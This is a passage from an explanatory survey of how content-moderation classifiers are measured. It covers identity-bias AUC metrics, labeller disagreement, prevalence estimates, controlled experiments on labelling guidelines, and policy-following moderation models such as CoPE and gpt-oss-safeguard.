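Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, half of them toxic. The older version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual", so among sentences containing that word, it separated toxic from harmless ones very well. Its BPSN AUC for the same word was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. Jigsaw had trained the newer version on extra harmless comments that mentioned such identities, and the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. For "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84, and for "lesbian" from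 0.67 to 0.98.

On real comments the improvement was smaller. Borkan and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the identities they mentioned. The newer version did better on comments under 100 characters, which Jigsaw's extra training data had mostly targeted, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Bias in the labels also affects the subgroup metrics. If the labellers too readily called comments about gay people toxic, a classifier with the same bias could score well on all three metrics. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes reliable labels.

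AUCs detect a shift in scores only if it is large enough to put posts in the wrong order. Harmless sentences containing "queer" or "black" scored higher than harmless sentences in general but still below nearly all the toxic ones, so the BPSN AUC stayed close to 1. To measure such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added two "average equality gaps". One compares the scores of harmless comments in the subgroup and the background, and the other does the same for toxic comments. Whether a shift matters depends on the threshold. A site that flags only very high scores might not be affected, but a site that sends posts with middling scores to reviewers would send them more harmless posts about these groups.

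### Scoring a classifier against people who disagree

All these metrics need a correct answer for each post, which developers usually get by majority vote. If six of ten labellers call a comment toxic, the test set records it as toxic, and a classifier that agrees gets full credit even though four labellers disagreed. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring what share of people would agree with the classifier's decision.

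Simply counting all ten labels would be too harsh, because some of them are slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to estimate each labeller's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers. They estimate the noise from cases where the same person labelled the same comment twice. Let *f* be the probability that a label differs from the labeller's primary label. Someone contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is off, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is

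*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments includes about 100,000 such repeated labels. Few comments had enough repeated labels for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly the labellers were split. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", labellers contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *f* about 18%.

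The next step removes this noise from the vote. For a yes-or-no question, the observed share *q* of toxic labels mixes people whose primary label is toxic (a share *q**) with slips in both directions: *q* = (1 − *f*)*q** + *f*(1 − *q**). Solving for *q** gives

*q** = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*),

with negative results set to zero. For the comment with six toxic labels out of ten, *q** is about 65%. The method thus attributes part of the minority vote to error and keeps the rest as real disagreement. Had only one labeller in ten dissented with the same *f*, it would have put the dissent down to noise altogether. Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compute ordinary metrics against all of them.

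They applied this to a toxicity model with an architecture popular in a Jigsaw competition. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the corrected labels. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514. Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from toxic labels that the model misses, many of them from people whom the majority outvoted.

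Gordon and colleagues also scored an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority answer and so gets a perfect score on an ordinary test set.

| Task | Metric | Oracle against all raw labels | Oracle after noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
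| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The correction makes little difference on most tasks, so slips explain only a small part of the disagreement about toxicity or adult content. People mostly agree about what a word means or what an image shows, so a majority vote works well for those questions.

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of every metric in the table. The oracle outputs only yes or no, and a classifier with graded scores could have a higher AUC. The real model's recall was slightly above the oracle's 0.494. The estimates also depend on how noise is measured. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predicted each labeller's answers from those of similar labellers and treated the prediction errors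 as noise. When they tried this on the toxicity data, the oracle's AUC was 0.806 instead of 0.734.

Their own validation of the correction was encouraging but partial. For 577 comments, some people had labelled the same comment three or more times, so each person's most frequent answer could serve as their primary label. The correction brought measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those answers, and AUC 36% closer. The large gap between toxicity and object recognition also appears in the raw labels, so it does not depend on the correction.

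The meaning of the lower score depends on whether the labelling is descriptive or prescriptive. In descriptive labelling, differences of opinion belong in the score. But when labellers are supposed to apply a written rule, someone who consistently overlooks an exception will give the same wrong answer each time, and the method will count that misreading as a stable opinion. The method also gives each labeller one vote, so a small group that receives most of the abuse still has little influence on the score.

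Gordon and colleagues later worked on that last problem with "jury learning", in which the developer specifies who should be on a panel and the model predicts that panel's judgement. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators chose panels that were more diverse than the full set of labellers, and that this changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

More recent studies have looked at where classifiers fail when labellers disagree. *HateXplain* (2020) introduced a dataset of posts that labellers sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports their agreement, corrected for chance, as 0.46. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in this dataset was between hateful and offensive. A model trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts that labellers agreed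 on and about 58% of the disputed ones. The gap was still 22 points when a model was trained on the full distribution of labels, and it grew to 28 points in a model with a separate output for each labeller.

Some of this drop is expected, because a different set of labellers might have reversed the majority on a disputed post. The majority-vote model's confidence in its boundary errors is more worrying. It averaged 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. A site that sent only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would therefore tend to miss the posts that people dispute. Muhumuza and colleagues tried three fixes after training, but none restored accuracy at the boundary. They conclude that developers need to change how they collect labels.

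### Measuring what stays up

Platforms also need to know how much violating content their users still see. Prevalence measures this:

Prevalence = views of violating content / all views.

To estimate prevalence, a platform draws a random sample of views, has people label the content, and divides the number of violating views by the sample size. Wei and colleagues cite Facebook's description of roughly this procedure. TSPA, however, describes prevalence as normally based on a random sample of all content, whether or not anyone saw it. If the harassing posts that remain on a site get ten times as many views as other posts, prevalence by views will be nearly ten times as high as prevalence by posts.

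Suppose the example site removes everything it flags, and all posts get equal views. Prevalence is then 0.2% at setting A (2,000 of the 982,100 remaining posts) and 0.5% at setting B. Prevalence does not measure wrongful removals, such as the 9,900 harmless posts removed at setting A. A team whose only target is prevalence could keep lowering the threshold and report progress each time, so it needs to measure wrongful removals separately.

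Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when violations are rare. To estimate a prevalence of 0.2% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, the site would have to label about 48,000 views, nearly all of them harmless. Wei and colleagues used a classifier to sort posts into bands, sampled from each band, and weighted the results by band size. In their simulations, this cut the labelling effort by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still decide whether each sampled post is a violation.

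The same sample gives an estimate of recall. Multiplying the share of violations among the posts left up by the number of those posts gives the number of missed violations. Adding the posts correctly removed gives the total number of violations, and recall is the share of these that the platform caught. In the keyword-filter example, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Estimating this figure to within a fifth of its value would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, precise enough to show that the filter missed most toxic comments.

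Prevalence depends on the guidelines as well as the content. Suppose a site's labellers find 50 violations in a sample of 10,000 views, a prevalence of 0.5%. The site then exempts insults between friends, and only 30 of the same views violate the new guidelines. Prevalence falls by 40%, to 0.3%, although users see the same content as before. The site can separate the effect of new guidelines from a change in content by labelling one sample under both sets of guidelines.

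Small differences in how researchers turn votes into labels can matter. Borkan and colleagues reported that 8.00% of their 1.8 million comments were toxic, whereas Wei and colleagues found 5.9% in a random sample of about 1.7 million from the same collection. The sample is too large for chance to explain the gap. One possible cause is that the two teams treated comments with evenly split votes differently.

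Labelling errors also distort prevalence estimates for rare violations. If the true prevalence is 0.2% and labellers wrongly mark 0.2% of harmless posts as violations, the estimate doubles to about 0.4%.

Platforms may also publish a proactive detection rate, which is the share of removals that software found before any user reported the post:

Proactive rate = removals found first by software / all removals.

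Unlike recall, this formula leaves out violations that nobody found. Two hypothetical sites each have 10,000 harassing posts. On the first, software finds 950 and users report another 50, so the proactive rate is 95%, but 9,000 posts stay up. On the second, software finds 5,000 and users report another 3,000, so the proactive rate is 62.5%, but only 2,000 posts stay up. The rate can even rise because users have given up reporting.

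Raw removal counts are no better as a measure of success. Wei and colleagues note that removals of hate speech may rise because there is more hate speech, because the platform is enforcing its rules more thoroughly, or because it has changed its policy. Similarly, according to TSPA, a low rate of decisions overturned on appeal can mean that moderators are usually right or that users have stopped appealing.

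### One target or several

The case for a single top-line metric is practical. A team may train dozens of versions of a classifier, most of them better than the last in some respects and worse in others. Without an agreed target, people can look at the results first and then argue for whichever number improved. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that it is simplest to build models with one metric for comparison, but they reject a single metric for bias because different types of bias can obscure one another.

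Jigsaw nevertheless needed one number to rank entries in a public competition on toxicity and bias. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) attributes the solution to that competition: a generalised mean that combines the AUCs of *N* identity groups,

M = [(1/*N*) × Σ AUCₛᵖ]^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 the generalised mean is the ordinary average, and the further *p* falls below zero, the more the worst-scoring groups count. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) gives the final score as a weighted sum of the overall AUC and three generalised means, one each for the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs.

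Someone who sees only such a score may have no reason to suspect that the classifier is failing one group. Suppose a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for nine groups and 0.57 for the tenth, which is little better than chance. The ordinary average is 0.91, while the generalised mean with *p* = −5 is 0.81, a much clearer warning. But if the overall AUC and the other two means are all 0.95 and the four parts have equal weight, the final score is 0.92. The organisers judged how much the tenth group matters when they chose *p* and the weights.

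Combining everything into expected cost gives the weights a plain meaning, but it still lets a large gain for most users outweigh a serious loss for a few. Gordon and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own disagreement-adjusted metric, since the quickest way to improve the score is to satisfy the largest group of labellers.

A team can keep one target and attach conditions to it. For example, it might aim for the highest recall, provided that precision on a random sample of the site's posts is at least 80% and the BPSN AUC is at least 0.90 for every group it tests. If the classifier meets the AUC condition, the 80% minimum rules out setting A, so the team would choose setting B. With a minimum precision of 40%, the team would choose setting A, which catches 3,000 more harassing posts than setting B but wrongly flags 8,910 more harmless ones.

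## Writing the labelling guidelines: controlled experiments

Every metric in the previous section compares a classifier's output with labels, and those labels depend partly on what the team asks its labellers. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the same posts or images to several groups of labellers and changing only the question, the form or the background information. Some have also trained a model on each group's labels and compared the results.

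### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

A harassment team whose rule forbids only threats, insults and slurs could label comments in two ways. It could ask labellers whether a comment contains each of these, and have software mark it as a violation if any answer is yes. Or it could show labellers the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods and found that they produce different labels, even when the rule is the same.

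They invented four codes, each of which prohibited three things. The dress code, for instance, ruled out high skin exposure, clothes with text or pictures on them, and short shorts or skirts. The other codes covered school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments on a discussion forum. Each code came with 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of labellers answered a yes-or-no question about each of the three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if the labeller reported any of them. A second group read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then gave reasons. Twenty people from each group labelled every item. In all, the researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. (They call the first group's labels "descriptive", by which they mean reports of fact. Descriptive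 labelling in the sense used earlier collects opinions.)

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for outfits and comments. Combining three answers could explain some of the gap. A labeller who wrongly says yes to each question 5% of the time would report at least one feature in 14% of harmless items, if the errors are independent. But this can't explain all of it, because the second group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

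The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. The two groups' answers differed significantly on only 3.5% of individual comments, compared with 37.8% of meals. Since the researchers tested each item at the 5% level, chance alone could produce 3.5%. But with 20 labels per group, the test detects only large differences, roughly 30 percentage points on a contested item. It would miss a shift of a few points across many comments, and the average over all 2,000 comments does show such a shift.

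Balagopalan and colleagues tested simpler explanations. One was that the second group knew more about the situation, so a third group answered the factual questions after reading their purpose, such as deciding whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The third group's labels still differed from the second group's. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

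The researchers suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. If so, labellers are following something like Elkan's cost rule from the previous section. A labeller who thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation should report a violation only when she is more than 67% sure, although she might call a skirt short when she is 51% sure.

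Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label, using ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested the models on new items that labellers had judged directly against the code. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged more items that people had found acceptable. On average, using factual labels instead of verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as removing 50% to 95% of a model's roughly 1,200 training items. For comments, training on verdicts improved ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing ALBERT with a larger model, BERT, improved it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and BERT did not always beat ALBERT.

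This comparison makes dataset size look less important than it often is. The models had already trained on large collections, and ALBERT's training had included the collection of news comments that the researchers sampled. Such models need few new examples, so removing most of the examples lowers their performance only slightly.

The result also depends on treating the verdicts as correct, which gives a model trained on verdicts an obvious advantage. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such a system is meant to reproduce human judgements about violations, but they accept that the right way to make those judgements is an open question. A platform that wants to apply its rule literally might prefer the factual labels. If it wants to match people's verdicts, it can check for the problem fairly cheaply by having labellers judge a test set directly against the rule.

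### Changing only the form

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, kept the tweets and definitions the same and varied only the layout of the form. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, another online marketplace, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech, offensive language or both. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and then used one of five versions of the form, assigned at random. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

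The researchers trained ten BERT models on the labels from each version and averaged their results. The table gives balanced accuracy on test tweets with labels from all five versions.

| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's balanced accuracy, offensive | Model's balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
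| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Labellers found a quarter more hate speech with version D than with version A, although the definition was the same. Labellers using version A applied the fewest labels of each kind. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or they may have exaggerated the difference between the categories because they saw them side by side. Kern and colleagues could not tell which, and say they should have included a sixth version with the boxes in reverse order. In versions D and E, labellers went through all their tweets twice, and they used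 a category less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired or bored.

The models differed less than the labels did. Their balanced accuracy varied by about three points for offensive language and two for hate speech. Their ranking also depended on the metric, as version A produced the best hate speech model by ROC AUC but the second worst by balanced accuracy. Models did no better on test labels from their own version of the form than on labels from the other versions, so they had probably not learned five distinct ideas of hate speech.

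The models' predictions also agreed with one another more than the labels did. For hate speech, chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions and 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels. Different people labelled each version, so the labels would have differed somewhat even if the forms had been identical. Training averages out some of this variation.

The effects of layout vary between experiments, so a team can't look up a correction for them. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier study by Beck and others in which labellers called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own experiment, the same change (version B compared with version C) made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. They suggest mixing several layouts within a project so that no single one influences all the labels.

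### Giving labellers a definition or background information

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing a definition changes people's answers. They asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own understanding. The definition covered promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on the basis of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

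People with the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% for those without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance in such a small experiment (p = 0.26). The result was clearer when Ross and colleagues asked whether Twitter should ban the tweet. People with the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, while those without it wanted to ban 17.6%, less than half the share they had called hate speech. People who saw the definition answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases, perhaps because the definition came from Twitter's list of forbidden conduct.

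The definition did not reliably make people agree. Across both groups and all the questions, agreement corrected for chance was only between 0.18 and 0.29, while content analysts usually want at least 0.66. Ross and his colleagues had themselves reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets, despite knowing the published definitions. Nevertheless, the two groups mostly agreed on which tweets were most often called hate speech (the correlation was 0.90). Averages over many people can therefore be fairly stable even when any two labellers often disagree. Ross and his colleagues did not train a model. They also tested only one short definition, so the experiment provides little evidence about guidelines with exceptions and borderline examples.

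Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead gave labellers information about the tweet's likely author. They were concerned about tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier they trained on a widely used dataset wrongly classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users.

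The researchers collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, using different Mechanical Turk workers for each condition. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's dialect, as inferred by software from its words, and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. The table shows how often labellers answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

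| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first group are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on the second question. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in the labelling rather than in the text. That interpretation fits the design, since all three groups saw the same tweets.

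The experiment does not show that the new labels were more accurate, because the researchers had no independent record of which tweets were offensive. They acknowledge that labellers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and such labellers might excuse real abuse as well. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this kind of prompting can also strengthen labellers' prejudices. Sap and colleagues do not report training a model on the new labels, so the labels' effect on a classifier remains unmeasured.

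### Examples in the instructions

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as definitions. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, compared three sets of instructions for outlining surgical instruments in images: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and the longer text with pictures. The 864 labellers worked on 14,040 images. Of the labellers, 156 were professionals from four labelling companies and the rest came from Mechanical Turk.

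The longer text made no significant difference, although professional labellers had said in a survey that detailed descriptions help. Adding pictures cut the odds of a severe error by 63% compared with the short text, where a severe error was an outline that missed the instrument entirely. Most of the improvement was on difficult images. Moderation guidelines can include sample posts for the same purpose, but people may dispute whether a sample post is harassment, whereas a surgical instrument has a correct outline.

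Examples can also narrow what people look for. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examines 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them made up of questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a pattern, such as starting with "how long", and about 60% of the workers' own contributions followed it. In the two datasets where the researchers tried instructions without examples, the pattern was much less common. Smaller models trained only on items with the pattern had an average F1 of 55.9 (out of 100) on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it.

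Labellers who choose from a fixed list of categories can't copy wording in this way, but they might still treat the examples as the limits of a category. When a survey question gives only common examples, respondents tend to leave out uncommon cases, according to *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024). If every example in a harassment guideline contains a slur, labellers may likewise overlook sustained mockery.

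### Who the labellers are

Labels may also differ because of who the labellers are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings.

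For posts in African American English, the associations were much weaker. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with rating the posts as racist and had no significant association with rating them as offensive. Black and white labellers did not differ significantly in their ratings. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative labellers rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive.

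Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In both studies, the researchers gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted people's own opinions. Labellers' beliefs probably influence ratings more under these conditions than under detailed guidelines.

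For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed three pools of American labellers: people who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, and as neither. They gave all three pools the same instructions, including Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments.

Overall, the pools gave similar ratings. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, for example, the third pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The third pool's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from the African American pool's, but its odds of calling a comment a threat were 29% lower.

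Individual comments showed more disagreement. For about 12% of them, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Of the comments with such large differences, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 49% of comments on which the pools' averages matched. Each pool gave a comment only five ratings, so some differences would occur by chance. Comparing two random halves of the same pool would show how many. All the labellers had passed a screening test that explained their mistakes, which may have made the pools' ratings more similar.

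To separate the influence of guidelines from that of identity, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. They could recruit two groups, randomly give half of each group a short definition and the other half detailed guidelines, and have everyone label the same posts. Suppose they obtained these shares of posts labelled as harassment:

| | Short definition | Detailed guidelines |
|---|---|---|
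| Group X | 30% | 24% |
| Group Y | 42% | 26% |

The gap between the groups falls from 12 points to 2, so group membership mattered mainly where the definition left room for opinion. If group Y had labelled 36% of posts as harassment under the detailed guidelines, the gap would have remained at 12 points, and the team would have had to decide which group's judgement to follow. Since researchers can't assign identity at random, a gap between groups might reflect differences in age or politics rather than identity itself.

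Rädsch and colleagues came closest to this design, because both professionals and crowd workers used all three sets of instructions. Other things being equal, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a crowd worker, a larger difference than pictures made. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors by a median of 34% at the companies and 14% on Mechanical Turk, so better instructions did not make up for the difference in workers. However, this study compared professional experience, not social identity, and none of the hate speech experiments above varied identity and guidelines together. Among labellers who supplied their age and gender, Balagopalan and colleagues found that differences in these did not explain the gap between facts and verdicts.

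### Labelling as a survey

Eckman and colleagues argue that developers should treat labelling as a kind of survey, since survey researchers have spent decades studying how questions influence answers. They describe four steps in answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and matching that judgement to one of the available answers. Someone labelling harassment could misunderstand "intimidation", forget an exception for quoted threats, judge too hastily, or find that no available label matches her judgement.

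People also settle for the first acceptable answer instead of considering them all, which survey researchers call satisficing. This is one possible explanation for the low rates with Kern and colleagues' one-screen form. Respondents often skip instructions and definitions too, particularly when they think they already know the concept, which might be why longer text did not help in the surgical experiment. Earlier items can also affect later answers. A labeller may find a post mild if the one before it was very hateful.

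Unlike ordinary respondents, labellers answer the same question many times. In this they resemble interviewers, each of whom can slightly influence every answer they collect. Eckman and colleagues represent labeller *k*'s personal tendency by a term λₖ, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If these tendencies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and everyone labels the same number of posts, the average tendency of *K* labellers has a standard deviation of 10/√*K* points, which is 5 points for 4 labellers and 1 point for 100. Survey organisations therefore use many interviewers and limit how much of the data each one collects.

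The calculation works only if the tendencies average out to zero. Hiring more labellers does not correct an error that they share. If a badly written instruction causes the error, the team has to rewrite the guidelines. If the error comes from a view that most labellers hold but other users do not, the team has to recruit different people.

Eckman and colleagues recommend several other survey techniques. Before the main job, a team can ask a few people to explain how they understand the instructions. During the job, it can record the time spent on each screen, warn people who answer too quickly to have read the text, and include posts with known labels. It can also limit how many posts each person labels, though this is wasteful when the policy takes a long time to learn. Most of these proposals still need testing on labelling tasks. Eckman and colleagues overstate the evidence when they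 say that asking about two categories on separate screens produces better models. Kern and colleagues found this for offensive language, but their results for hate speech were mixed, and they did not recommend any of the five layouts.

### Crowd workers, short tasks and older models

Almost all the labellers in the moderation experiments were crowd workers. Trained moderators know their policy better, so changing the layout of a form or adding a short definition might affect them less. But they also label far more posts, so fatigue might affect them more. Each person judged 20 posts in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, and at most 50 in the one by Kern and colleagues.

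The instructions were also short. Balagopalan and colleagues' codes had three conditions each, and a large platform's policy is far longer. Long guidelines leave less to opinion but are harder for labellers to remember, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. The studies of online posts used English text and North American labellers, except for Ross and colleagues' study of German tweets.

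BERT and ALBERT are also small by current standards. Parmar and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive to patterns copied from the instructions, so accidental features of the labels may matter less for newer classifiers. But a larger model does not remove a consistent shift in the labels. In the comment experiment, BERT trained on factual labels was less accurate on average than the smaller ALBERT trained on verdicts.

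Language models can now do some of the labelling. In 2023 Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether a task's layout affects these models as it affects people. Rewording the policy in a model's prompt tests a related kind of sensitivity. Kern and colleagues also expected more projects to have a model suggest labels for people to check. Eckman and colleagues warn that people tend to trust such suggestions too much and leave errors uncorrected. A model's misreading of the guidelines could then end up in labels that the team records as human judgements.

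## Using the written policy as the classifier's instructions: tests of language models

When a site edits the policy in a language model's prompt, the change applies from the next post if the model follows the new text.

Suppose the discussion site gives a model this harassment policy: "A post violates this policy if it contains an insult or threat aimed at a person. Criticism of ideas does not violate it." Users complain that the site removes their posts when they quote abuse they have received, so the site adds a sentence: "Quoted abuse does not violate this policy." The table gives the labels a careful reader would assign. The last column gives the labels under a narrower exemption for people who quote abuse to report it or ask for help.

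| Post | Original policy | All quoted abuse exempt | Exempt only when reporting or seeking help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a pathetic idiot. Log off." | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| "A stranger wrote to me, 'I know where you live, watch your back.' Should I call the police?" | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| "To quote my brother, 'you are a worthless idiot'." | Violation | Allowed | Violation |

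The first exemption lets anyone insult people by using quotation marks. The narrower one closes this loophole, but the model has to work out why someone is quoting. The model may also not produce the labels the team intends. If it strongly associates threats with harassment, it might keep flagging the second post regardless of what the policy allows.

### CoPE: training on policies that contradict each other

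*CoPE*, from the company Zentropi and Stanford University, describes an attempt to train a model not to rely on such associations. The method, contradictory example training, pairs the same post with several policies that disagree about it. Suppose a mild insult appears with five harassment policies, three of which forbid it. A model that ignored the policies would do best by answering "violation" every time, and would be wrong in two cases out of five. To do better, it has to use the text of the policy.

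The team covered seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. In each area they started with a moderate policy and wrote four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small edits to each policy, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which gave them 15 to 25 policies per area. They labelled the same posts under every policy and used these labels to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model takes a policy and a post and returns 1 or 0.

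Labelling everything by hand would have taken too long, so software did most of it:

1. The team drafted a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, reword it without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the posts under both wordings.
3. Where the two labels differed, people picked the one that was more faithful to the original policy.
4. The team revised the policy to remove ambiguities and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

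*CoPE* held back some posts and policy variants for testing. People did not review posts on which SafetyKit gave the same answer under both wordings. If SafetyKit misread both wordings in the same way, the mistake could end up in both the training and test labels, and CoPE would be marked correct for repeating it. *CoPE* describes the 0.9 requirement as agreement among human raters, but the procedure measures how consistently one piece of software labels posts under two wordings.

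The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. Ethos is a public hate speech dataset, and the other tests are the team's own.

| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 97% | 78% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 78% | 84% |
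| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 64% | 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 100% | 17% | 30% |

CoPE equalled or beat GPT-4o on F1 in every row of the table, and the team estimates that it is 1% of the size of frontier models. Harassment was its worst area, and the team could not tell whether the labels were inconsistent or the task was harder. GPT-4o never wrongly flagged a post for harassment but missed 83% of the violations, so a site that mainly wants to avoid wrongful removals might still prefer it.

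CoPE's lead over models with fixed categories was much smaller on Ethos, an outside dataset, than on the team's own hate speech test. On the team's test, its F1 was 11 points higher than that of Google's ShieldGemma and 17 points higher than that of Meta's LlamaGuard 3. On Ethos, the leads were 2 points and 1 point. Fixed-category models were bound to do poorly on policies they could not apply, and CoPE is meant to overcome that limitation. But the team's test also suited CoPE because it was trained on labels made in the same way.

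The team tested only English text. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so their results don't show whether CoPE could apply the narrower exemption for quoted abuse.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. Developers can download the models and supply their own policies. The models write out their reasoning before giving a label and can apply several policies to a text at once.

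OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models by training its general-purpose gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for consistent judgements.

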